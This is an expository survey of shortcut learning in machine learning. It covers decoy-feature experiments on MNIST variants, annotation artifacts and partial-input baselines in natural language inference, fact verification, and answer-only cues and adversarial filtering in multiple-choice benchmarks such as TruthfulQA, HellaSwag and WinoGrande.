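Ross and colleagues also tried to do without marks. They trained one network, found the pixels with the largest gradients, and trained a second network with a penalty on those pixels. They could repeat this to get a series of networks that used different features. On Decoy MNIST, the second network matched the score for ordinary MNIST, though some later ones relied on the squares again. An expert still has to decide which network uses the right features. Accuracy on matched data can't show this, because a network that relies on the squares will also score very well.

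### What the penalty misses between training images

The gradient penalty applies only at the training images. The ten shades in Decoy Fashion-MNIST are 25 levels apart, so a network's output could in principle change in steps, flat at each shade and steep between them. The penalty would then be zero, but the network could still use the shade to identify the class. The 89.4% score indicates that this did not happen much in that experiment.

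*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) showed a similar failure with points on a plane. The network was supposed to ignore the vertical coordinate, so its boundary should have been a pair of vertical lines. With the gradient penalty, the boundary was nearly vertical at every training point but curved between them. A strong penalty on the weights straightened it, but such smoothing can also make the intended feature harder to learn.

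Their alternative is to look for the most damaging change to the marked pixels, within a set limit, and train the network to give the right label despite it. They tested it on a harder version of Decoy MNIST, where the decoy is as large as the digit, sits beside it and swaps sides at random. In the test images, the decoy always indicates a wrong digit. An uncorrected network scored 15.1%, one trained with the gradient penalty scored 72.5%, and one trained on harmful changes scored about 68%. A network trained with both methods scored 96.9%.

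Heo and colleagues measured the gradients to explain the jump. The penalty had weakened the digit's influence as well as the decoy's. Training on harmful changes preserved the digit's influence, but with half the image marked, there were too many possible changes to cover.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* combines the two ideas by penalising the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of each training image. Finding that maximum exactly is impractical, so one version calculates an upper limit for it. On Decoy MNIST, this version scored 97.0%, compared with 92.2% for the original penalty and 63.9% for no correction. But Friedrich and colleagues got 98.8% with the original penalty on the same kind of data, so the choice of network and settings can evidently matter as much as the newer method.

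### Better explanations without better behaviour

The assumption behind penalising explanations is that changing a model's explanation changes the model. Dembinsky and colleagues tested this assumption on their images of Fashion-MNIST garments set against colour photographs. The cue was a square, the background or a colour cast, and each method was given a mask of the garment.

The simplest of the four methods trains the network on an extra copy of each image that keeps only the garment and fills the rest with the average background colour. Another covers the garment and trains the network to give all ten classes equal probability. The other two use the network's explanation map, which highlights the parts of the image that influenced its prediction. One penalises highlights outside the garment, and the other rewards a map that matches the garment's shape.

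Training on the garment alone gave the clearest gains on the randomised test, up to 4.8 percentage points on average. The two methods that act on explanations increased the share of highlighting on the garment by up to 14 points, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. These figures are probably optimistic because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the randomised test, which a developer could not build without knowing the cue.

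Many of the gains came with lower accuracy on the matched test, where using the cue still helps. A public ranking based on matched data could therefore place a corrected model below an uncorrected one.

To find out which feature a corrected network was using, the researchers reused their images that showed only the garment or only the cue. In these images, the average background colour replaces everything else. When the cue was the background photograph, they also filled in the place where the garment had been, so that the network could not use its outline to classify the image. They measured preference by subtracting the accuracy on cues from the accuracy on garments. A network that scores 80% on garments and 30% on cues has a preference of 50 points for the garment.

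The two scores are more informative than their difference, which can improve just because the network gets worse at using the cue. Training with the garment covered sometimes lowered both scores, which should not count as a success. Training on the garment alone most reliably shifted networks towards using the garment, especially when the cue was a square or a background that strongly predicted the class.

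A colour cast is harder to remove than a corner square because it also covers the garment, so no mask can separate the tint from the garment's shape. Cutting out the garment removes the square but keeps the tint. A penalty on pixels outside the garment doesn't stop the model from using the tint inside it. A counterexample for this cue would have to change the colour of the whole image.

The gain of at most 1.6 points seems to conflict with the 31-point gain that Friedrich and colleagues got from a gradient penalty. Part of the reason is that their cue was always right in training, which left more room for improvement, and their masks marked the square exactly. The formulas also differ. Dembinsky and colleagues rescale each explanation so that its values add up to one, then penalize the share outside the garment. Suppose the garment's gradients add up to 6 and the square's to 4, so 40% of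 the total lies outside. If the garment's total rises to 16, the share outside falls to 20%, although the output is as sensitive to the square as before. The original penalty would not fall, because it uses the size of the gradients. Neither study tested whether this accounts for the difference.

Explanations can also become less accurate while looking better. Dembinsky and colleagues measured accuracy by altering the most highlighted pixels first and seeing how soon the prediction changed. In one case, they combined all four methods on data where the square matched the correct label 95% of the time. The network scored higher on the randomised test, its predictions favoured the garment more, and its explanations highlighted the garment more. But the explanations did worse on the accuracy check, which suggests that the highlights had shifted towards the garment more than the network's behaviour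 had. Before the correction, a map that highlighted the square accurately described a network that used it.

Explanation methods can also highlight a patch that the model no longer uses. Friedrich and colleagues found that the gradient penalty reduced the share of the square highlighted by gradient maps on Fashion-MNIST from 25.0% to zero. Two other explanation methods still highlighted 24.2% and 27.4% of it, although accuracy had fully recovered. Scores on randomised data are better evidence than any of these maps of whether a correction worked.

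### When the data contain several cues

Penalising a network for using the square does not determine what it uses instead. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) studied what happens when another cue is available. It introduced UrbanCars, an image dataset in which the task is to tell city cars from country cars. The background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

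An ordinary network scored 97.6% when the background and object both matched the label. Its accuracy fell by about 15 points when only the background was misleading, by 11 when only the object was, and by 69 when both were. The drop was smaller with one misleading cue because the other still indicated the right answer.

Li and colleagues then applied four methods that use labels for the cue, several of which reweight or resample the training images. When the methods used labels only for the object, the loss from a misleading background grew from 15.4 points to between 19.1 and 60.2. When they used labels only for the background, the loss from a misleading object grew from 11.3 points to between 13.6 and 36.4. A developer who tested only the corrected cue would miss these increases. The network probably relies more on the unlabeled cue because that cue is still right in 95% of the training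 images, which makes it the easiest substitute.

With labels for both cues, one method reduced the losses to 2.2 and 1.0 points, but its accuracy on matched data fell to 89.0%.

Unlike these methods, counterexamples change the cue in the image itself. The one counterexample method in the UrbanCars comparison removed the accuracy loss from the object and raised the loss from the background only from 15.3 to 16.0 points, which is little evidence of a trade-off. The evidence is somewhat stronger on ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons have a watermark that networks use as a cue for that class. When Li and colleagues changed the texture of training images to make networks rely less on it, adding a watermark to test photographs of cartons raised accuracy on them by 36 points, compared with 30 without the texture change.

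Li and colleagues' own solution trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered image and uses another classifier to weight the layers' outputs. On UrbanCars, it reduced the drop in accuracy when both cues were misleading from 69.2 points to 5.9, with 96.7% accuracy on matched data. It doesn't need a label for the cue in each image, but the developer must know which types of cue to alter. They accept this limit, citing earlier theoretical work that found it impossible to remove shortcuts without any assumptions about what they are.

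## Predicting entailment from one sentence instead of two

Natural language inference is a long-standing test of language understanding. The people who wrote its test items accidentally left cues in them, unlike the experimenters who deliberately add the square to Fashion-MNIST.

Each item is a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The task is to decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or could be either true or false given the premise (neutral). If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral. The intended solution is to compare the two sentences. A model that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guessing, because the same sentence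 can follow from one premise and contradict another.

### How crowd workers gave away the labels

The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), from 2015, contains about 570,000 sentence pairs. The premises are captions of photographs on Flickr. For each caption, crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true. A later dataset, MultiNLI (also called MNLI), used the same method with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources.

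Workers who write many such sentences develop habits, and the habits differ by label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, call the resulting patterns annotation artifacts. An easy way to contradict a caption is to negate it. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". For entailments, workers often chose a vaguer word, such as "instrument" for a guitar. For neutral sentences, they added a purpose, a cause or an adjective that the caption didn't mention.

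To find the most telling words, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label))]

The ratio inside the brackets is 1 if the word is equally common under every label, and 3 if it occurs under only one of three equally common labels. Every count was increased by 100 so that very rare words would not top the list.

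"Outdoors" and "animal" were among the five strongest signs of entailment in SNLI. Both words appear in the dog example in the workers' instructions, which probably encouraged workers to use such words. "Cat" was a sign of contradiction, most likely because many of the photographs show dogs. "Sleeping" was another, because it contradicts almost any caption that describes an activity.

No single word is enough to predict many of the labels. In either dataset, none of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction appears in more than a small share of the contradictions, at most 3.2% in SNLI and 7.6% in MNLI. But a model can combine many weak cues, including the length of the hypothesis. About half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments.

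### Leaving out the premise

To measure how well these cues together predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a sentence as a collection of words and two-word phrases, on the hypotheses alone. A model like this is called a partial-input baseline because it is given only part of each item, which should not be enough to answer it. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, while always choosing the most common label would score 34.3%. On MNLI it scored 53.9%, compared with 35.4% for the most common label.

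The 67% accuracy on SNLI includes lucky guesses. As a rough estimate, if the classifier can identify the label from the hypothesis alone for a share k of the items, and guesses the most common label for the rest, with 34.3% accuracy, then k = (67.0 − 34.3)/(100 − 34.3), or about 50%. The same calculation gives 29% for MNLI.

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the same test on ten datasets with a larger neural network. People wrote the hypotheses in some of the datasets, while in others they only labelled ready-made pairs, or a program converted data from another task.

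| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses or labels | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote hypotheses | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MNLI (development set) | Workers wrote hypotheses | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SciTail | Workers labelled pairs | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Workers labelled pairs | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| ADD-1 | Workers labelled pairs | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | Workers labelled pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% |
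| MPE | Workers labelled pairs | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| SPR | Program converted data | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Program converted data | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | Program converted data | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Gains over the majority baseline were largest where workers wrote the hypotheses. But automatic conversion can leave cues too. On SPR, the hypothesis-only network beat the best published result for models that had both sentences (80.6%). In FN+, a program made false hypotheses by replacing one word of the premise, which sometimes produced ungrammatical sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". A model can spot these without seeing the premise.

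### Easy and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues then used fastText to split the test sets into easy items, which it had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard items, which it had mislabelled. They trained three of the best models of the time on both sentences and scored them separately on the easy and hard items.

| Model | SNLI easy | SNLI hard | MNLI easy | MNLI hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
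| Decomposable Attention | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

They concluded that the models relied heavily on annotation artifacts. The gap supports this, but an item can be easy for more than one reason. For example, "animal" is a cue for entailment, but a dog really is an animal, so a model that compares the sentences will also find such an item easy. The scores on hard items also show that the models had learned more than fastText's cues, since a model that copied fastText's answers would by definition score 0% on those items.

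Deleting the easy items would not produce a clean dataset. If designers removed every contradiction that contains "no", the word would appear only in neutral and entailed hypotheses and become a cue for those labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the cues across labels instead.

### The word-overlap rule and HANS

A model can use both sentences and still take a shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons: Diagnosing Syntactic Heuristics in Natural Language Inference*, tested whether models follow the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. This rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it also wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails the same hypothesis.

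Training on MNLI does little to discourage this rule, which gives the correct label for 2,158 of the training pairs it applies to and the wrong label for 261 (89% accuracy). About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model could handle these with another simple rule.

McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. The rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words gives the correct label for only half of the pairs. Some pairs test narrower versions of the rule, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise or a complete clause within it. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" contains the clause "the artist slept" but does not entail it. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing scores about 50%.

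The best of the four models tested was BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of text and then fine-tuned, or trained further, for a specific task. After fine-tuning on MNLI, it scored 84% on the MNLI test. On HANS, it labelled 95% to 99% of the pairs correctly where the rule was right. Where the rule was wrong, it scored 16% on general word overlap, 4% on unbroken stretches and 16% on clauses. The other models scored between 1% and 11% on these pairs.

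BERT failed every time the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Earlier tests had shown that it could tell subjects from objects, so McCoy and colleagues attribute the failure mostly to training data that didn't show the difference matters. Crowd workers scored only 76% on HANS, but they did about equally well whether or not the shortcut gave the right answer. Three linguists averaged 97%.

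These failures show that the models had learned a bad rule, but not how much it raised their MNLI scores. The strict rule applies to only 2,419 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs, or 0.6%. If the test set is similar, the rule can account for very little of an 84% score. A looser tendency to answer "entailment" when the sentences share many words could affect far more items, but HANS doesn't measure how many.

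McCoy and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding 30,000 pairs from the HANS templates to the training data, and BERT's accuracy rose to almost 100% on every part of HANS. The fix was less reliable when they left some templates out. In one experiment, BERT's accuracy fell from almost 100% to 0% on pairs such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors". The added data still included passive sentences that did not entail their hypotheses, so BERT had probably learned to answer "non-entailment" whenever the premise was passive.

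### How current language models do

BERT still fails in the same way. When *UNMASK* (2026) repeated the experiment, BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on the pairs where general word overlap is misleading.

Newer language models, which can follow instructions without training on MNLI, do much better. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) found that OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. Giving it a diagram of each sentence's meaning raised its HANS score to 87% but lowered its MNLI score to 75%, because the diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences and made it answer "non-entailment" too often. A higher HANS score can therefore come from a bias toward "non-entailment" rather than better inference.

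In the most recent study, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. They used two other models to write new items from recent Wikipedia text, and volunteers checked the labels. For 148 of these items, they told the writing models to avoid the best-known cues in the hypothesis. All eight tested models scored between 93% and 98% on these items, so current models can draw simple inferences without those cues.

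They can also exploit cues when they have little else to go on. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns from existing benchmarks and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

R = 100 · (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

The seven models that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 70% of their advantage on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues. Only Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept similar shares on both, 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. One open model, OLMo 3 32B, still labelled a little over 70% of the MNLI items correctly when they contained no nouns.

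Models may have seen MNLI during training, so they could be recalling its answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked this with new items in MNLI's style, which no model could have seen. When they removed the nouns, every model kept more of its advantage on the items with cues than on those without. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not" and "no", all seven models tested this way kept more of their advantage on the items without cues. Memory can't explain that pattern. However, a single volunteer checked most of the items, and the hypotheses without cues were longer.

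Deleting the nouns removes much of the information a model needs for the intended solution. This experiment therefore shows which cues models use when that information is missing, but not how often they use those cues when the sentences are complete.

### What a low baseline score proves

A partial-input baseline is a separate model that researchers both train and test on incomplete items. If it beats the majority baseline, the part of the input it receives carries information about the label. A low score does not prove that the dataset is sound, nor does a high score prove that ordinary models ignore the rest of the input, although researchers have often drawn these conclusions. The same limits apply when researchers withhold the question from a multiple-choice test or the video from a video benchmark.

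Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a dataset can be trivial to solve even when a hypothesis-only model fails on it. They made three copies of each SNLI item, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can't beat chance on this dataset because it sees the same hypothesis with all three labels, but a model given both sentences only has to read the answer in the premise.

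A premise-only baseline would reveal this trick, so Feng and colleagues designed another that neither baseline can reveal. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, and the combination of the two words determined the label.

| Code word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
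| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so one code word alone doesn't help predict the label, but the two together always determine it. The word-overlap rule in HANS is a natural example of such a cue, since a model must see both sentences to detect overlap.

Feng and colleagues also looked for hidden cues in the real SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.1% with the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when they added the last noun of the premise. The 4.5-point gain equals 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. In one item that model got wrong, the extra noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying". The label was contradiction, and in similar training items children were smiling at a camera. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the noun looks useless to a person, but it carries some real information, since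 people usually smile for photographs.

A low score can also mean that the baseline learned badly. The network that Poliak and colleagues trained on SICK always gave the most common label, although earlier researchers had found that negation and word overlap strongly predict the labels in that dataset. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) reports low hypothesis-only scores for several new ways of collecting data, but warns that the training sets may have been too small for the scores to mean much.

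### What a high baseline score proves

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, argue that a model can learn to use the premise even if the hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the label. They selected SNLI items that a simple model, usually one given only the hypothesis, had labelled correctly. They then rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed, much as in a contrast set. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise set in a green field. They moved the scene to the Sahara so that the premise entailed the hypothesis.

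RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, labelled about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items correctly after fine-tuning on ordinary SNLI pairs. A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answers, so RoBERTa must have used the premise for many of these items. It did worst on items edited from neutral to entailment, getting 42% correct. Cues for neutral, such as an added purpose, may be especially hard to overcome, but the 42% figure comes from only 50 items.

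Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning that models might ignore the premise, but does not prove that they do. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) tested this on more datasets by replacing each premise with a random one from another item. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so the right answer is neutral. They counted how often a model changed its answer on items it had first labelled entailment or contradiction.

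When researchers changed the input, fine-tuned models changed 97% to 100% of their answers on RTE, an older and smaller dataset, but only 47% to 82% on MNLI. A high score from a model given only part of the input did not always predict this failure to respond to changes. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, such a model scored as high as 98.5%, yet ordinary models nearly always changed their answers when the input changed.

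The results for MNLI seem less favourable than those of Srikanth and Rudinger, but the tests differ. The edited SNLI premises still described the same scene as the hypothesis, while random premises usually do not. MNLI's workers wrote every hypothesis for a particular premise, so models trained on it have seen few unrelated pairs, which may explain some of the failures. The random-premise test also misses other shortcuts, such as relying on word overlap. A model that does this would pass easily because unrelated sentences share few words.

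Elazar and colleagues then added pairs with random premises to the training data. T5-large, another language model, changed 99.7% of its answers after this training, up from 71.5%. Its accuracy on MNLI was 89.3% before and after, so the benchmark score did not reflect the improvement.

Deleting the premise only at test time is less informative than also training without it. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), BERT and similar models fell to about 35% accuracy on MNLI without the premise, no better than the majority baseline. They might depend on the premise, but the drop might also have occurred because they were trained only on items that included one.

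A high score without the full input doesn't always come from an artifact. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave language models the yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, without the passages that contain the evidence. The models kept 64% to 89% of their advantage over chance. A classifier trained only on the questions did no better than the majority baseline on the three most recent test sets, so the wording probably contained few clues to the answers. The models most likely relied on biomedical facts learned in training. Relying on those facts is still a shortcut if the benchmark is meant to test reading, but rewording the questions would not remove it.

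### Recognising missing evidence in fact verification

A similar problem has reappeared in fact verification, where a model has to decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does not give enough information. The "not enough information" label resembles "neutral", and dataset designers have to create evidence for it. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, studied how the designers' choices affect what a model learns.

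They used SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims and abstracts, and built the "not enough information" items in five ways:

- a fixed marker, or placeholder, that says there is no evidence
- a passage on an unrelated subject
- sentences from predictable positions in a document that don't settle the claim
- a passage that shares many words with the claim but does not settle it
- a sentence from a document cited for the claim that does not settle it

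If examples labelled as having insufficient information use a placeholder as evidence, a model only has to recognise the placeholder. If they use unrelated passages, it can learn to notice the change of subject instead. A claim-only baseline would miss both cues. An evidence-only baseline would detect the placeholder but could miss the change of subject, because noticing it requires comparing the evidence with the claim. Testing whether a model can judge that the information is insufficient therefore requires related evidence.

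Qiu and colleagues trained models on one type and tested them on the others, without changing the "supports" and "refutes" items. They scored the "not enough information" label by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of these items a model finds with how often it is right when it gives this label. After training on placeholders, DeBERTa, a language model in the BERT family, scored 1.000 on placeholders and 0.000 on both types of related evidence. Two other models got the same scores, and all three did so in each of five training runs.

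Some related passages might settle the claim, so two people checked a sample of 250 and confirmed that 89.2% were insufficient. The final test used 54 confirmed items. After training on placeholders, DeBERTa classified none of them correctly and gave the correct label an average probability of 1.3%. Training on unrelated passages raised the share it classified correctly to 21.6%, and training on passages with many shared words raised it to 69.1%.

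The fall to zero is more extreme than anything in the Fashion-MNIST patch task, but in that task the garment was still visible beside the square, so a network could learn both. The placeholder training data has no examples of related but insufficient evidence, so a model cannot learn the intended solution from it.

It can even lose an ability it already had. Qiu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, before and after fine-tuning.

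| Fine-tuning data | F1 on placeholders | F1 on related evidence | Confirmed hard items recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.847 | 0.793 | 96.3% |
| Placeholders only | 1.000 | 0.054 | 1.1% |
| Related evidence only | 0.920 | 0.834 | 90.0% |
| All five types | 0.955 | 0.817 | 85.6% |

The 96.3% in the top row partly reflects a bias toward answering "not enough information". Before fine-tuning, Qwen gave this answer for 45.3% of the test items, although it was correct for only 34.5%. After training on all five types, Qwen gave it for 34.3% and became much better at recognising refuted claims. The lower share of hard items in the bottom row therefore doesn't mean that the model got worse at the task.

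Placeholders are a deliberately extreme case, and the full comparison covers only SciFact. Smaller experiments on two Wikipedia datasets, FEVER and HoVer, showed the same drop from 1.000 to 0.000. For HoVer, the researchers removed one of several facts needed to check the claim, and the model trained on placeholders never detected the omission.

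## Choosing the right answer without reading the question

Hiding the question in a multiple-choice item gives a partial-input baseline much like the hypothesis-only one. If one of four options is correct, a model that sees only the options should be right about 25% of the time, unless the options contain clues to the answer.

The answer options alone often reveal which one is correct, because the correct and wrong options have different origins. The correct option usually comes from an exam key or a real text, while a person or a language model has to make up the wrong ones. People tend to qualify the correct option until it is strictly true, which makes it longer and more cautious. Language models leave other traces in the wrong options they write, such as bad grammar and absurd details.

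Here are the options of an invented item, without its question:

- A. They all die within a day.
- B. None of them survives for more than 24 hours.
- C. Most of them become less active, though a few species do not.
- D. They turn to stone.

In a multiple-choice question about what happens to snails in cold weather, options A and B mean the same thing, so neither can be correct if only one option is. D is absurd. That leaves C, which is also the longest option and the only cautious one. A test-taker could therefore choose C without knowing that the question is about snails.

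*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a well-known benchmark, had the same flaw. It contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. Lin, Hilton and Evans originally wanted models to answer in their own words, so they wrote many reference answers as paraphrases of each other to help graders recognise different wordings. They also made a multiple-choice version, with one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones for each question. Because only one option was correct, a model could rule out options that meant the same thing as each other without reading the question.

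In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, the researcher Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) used two rules to choose answers without reading the question: discard any option that implies another option, and look for the odd one out. In theory, these rules score 79.6%. A program that used a language model to apply them scored 66.6%, compared with 22.4% for guessing. Turner later acknowledged a hand-labelling mistake that Alex Cloud had pointed out, so the theoretical score may be slightly too high.

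Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded with a two-option version in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. They paired each correct answer with one incorrect answer that expressed the misconception and, where possible, had a similar format and length. They also argued that models had not exploited the old flaw much, since nearly all scored higher with two options than with the full set. This is weak evidence because guessing earns 50% with two options and at most 20% with five or six, so scores should rise anyway.

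### How well models do with only the options

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open language models only the answer options from three benchmarks, without the questions, along with a few solved examples. ARC tests school science, MMLU tests many academic subjects, and the task in HellaSwag is to pick the most plausible continuation of a short text. The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest margin was on HellaSwag, where LLaMA-2 70B scored 58.5%, 33 points above the baseline.

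Exact memorisation of the answers is an unlikely explanation for the models' accuracy. The researchers tested for it by showing the models the question with the correct answer in all four positions, so that only a model that had memorised the item could reliably give the right letter. They also tried blank options and no options at all. Accuracy rose above the baseline only once, and only slightly.

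They then asked the models to judge each option separately as true or false. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, which suggests that they had been comparing the options. On HellaSwag, two of the three models tested this way did better when they judged each ending separately, apparently because many of the wrong endings look wrong on their own.

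Prompting an ordinary model can miss cues that a trained classifier would find. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on new items. The last column of the table gives the estimated share of items it could answer without guessing, calculated with the formula used for the hypothesis-only baselines: (accuracy − chance)/(100 − chance).

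| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone | Estimated share answered without guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 83% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% | 27% |

The revised TruthfulQA therefore still had strong cues. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options instead of four, and its designers used GPT-4 Turbo to write the extra ones. The added options lowered the score from guessing but made the correct option easier to identify. Without training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on the options of MMLU-Pro. The 41% measures how well the correct answer can be predicted from the options alone, and a model that also sees the question may not use all of those cues.

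### Replacing the weakest wrong options

HellaSwag's high score is surprising because its designers had tried to remove such cues. Their method, adversarial filtering, replaces wrong options that a classifier can easily spot. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for a dataset of 113,000 items about what happens next in a video. Each item gives a caption and the start of the next one. The real ending is the correct answer, and a language model wrote the others.

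The language model produced 1,023 candidate endings per item, and a program assigned nine of them to the item. The program then split the items at random, trained a classifier on 80% of them to tell real endings from generated ones, and tested it on the rest. In each test item, the program replaced two endings that the classifier had ranked below the real one with unused candidates that the classifier scored as more likely to be real. It repeated the process with new random splits until the classifier's accuracy stopped falling.

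The classifier combined four models that used only stylistic features, such as length, word choice and how predictable the text was. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to almost chance. Crowd workers then removed generated endings that were gibberish or too plausible. People scored 88% on the finished items, while the best models scored below 60%.

BERT soon reached 86.7%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that it still scored 74.8% when trained and tested on the endings alone. When the words of each ending were also shuffled, it scored 60.4%, so BERT could often recognise the real ending just from which words were in it.

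To find out why the filtering had failed, they repeated it with BERT as the classifier. With endings from SWAG's language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%. Swapping one ending for another can't help if all the candidates share the same flaw. Accuracy fell below 30% when the endings came from a better generator, OpenAI's first GPT model.

HellaSwag used this stronger combination to build 70,000 items from video captions and WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. BERT scored 47.3% on the test set, compared with 95.6% for people. But the filter could remove only cues that BERT detected. Models released several years later detect more, and the options-only scores of 58.5% and 87% came from those models.

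Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, used a language model to look for flaws in all 10,042 public validation items and checked a sample against human judgements. The model flagged language errors in 68.6% of the sets of wrong options but in only 24.1% of the correct options. In 85.1% of the items, at least one wrong option was implausible regardless of the context, such as one that recommended car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl".

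When the researchers removed the context, about 68% of the models' answers stayed the same, including many wrong ones. All ten models in one comparison answered the same 18% of items correctly without the context. As with the hypothesis-only baselines, these results show that the models didn't need the context to choose those answers, though they may still have used it when it was there.

Removing flawed items from HellaSwag did not eliminate this shortcut. Models prompted with only the options scored lower on GoldenSwag, a cleaned subset, than on the full dataset. But Chandak and colleagues' trained classifier scored 93% on GoldenSwag, higher than it did on all of HellaSwag.

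### Dropping the most predictable items with AFLite

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, used AFLite, a different form of adversarial filtering that deletes whole items instead of replacing options. WinoGrande follows the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written problems about what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" mean the suitcase.

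The two versions are twins. They protect against shortcuts because a cue in the words they share points to the same answer both times, so it is right once and wrong once. Crowd workers wrote WinoGrande's items as twins too, and other workers approved 53,000 of them. Sakaguchi and colleagues used 6,000 to fine-tune RoBERTa and then discarded them. They used RoBERTa to turn each of the remaining 47,000 items into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and ran AFLite on the embeddings:

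1. Train 64 simple linear classifiers, each on a different random set of 10,000 items.
2. Have each classifier predict the answers to the items it did not train on.
3. Score each item by the share of these predictions that are correct.
4. Delete the 500 items with the highest scores, as long as each scores at least 0.75.
5. Repeat with the remaining items, and stop when a round deletes fewer than 500 or fewer than 10,000 remain.

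In the first round, about 50 of the 64 classifiers make a prediction for each item, so AFLite can delete an item that about 38 of them get right. Using many random sets makes an item less likely to get a high score by luck.

AFLite found patterns that word counts would miss. One item it deleted described a monkey that loved to play with balls but ignored blocks "because he found them exciting". A model can choose the balls by matching the positive tone of "exciting" with "loved", though neither word gives away the answer on its own.

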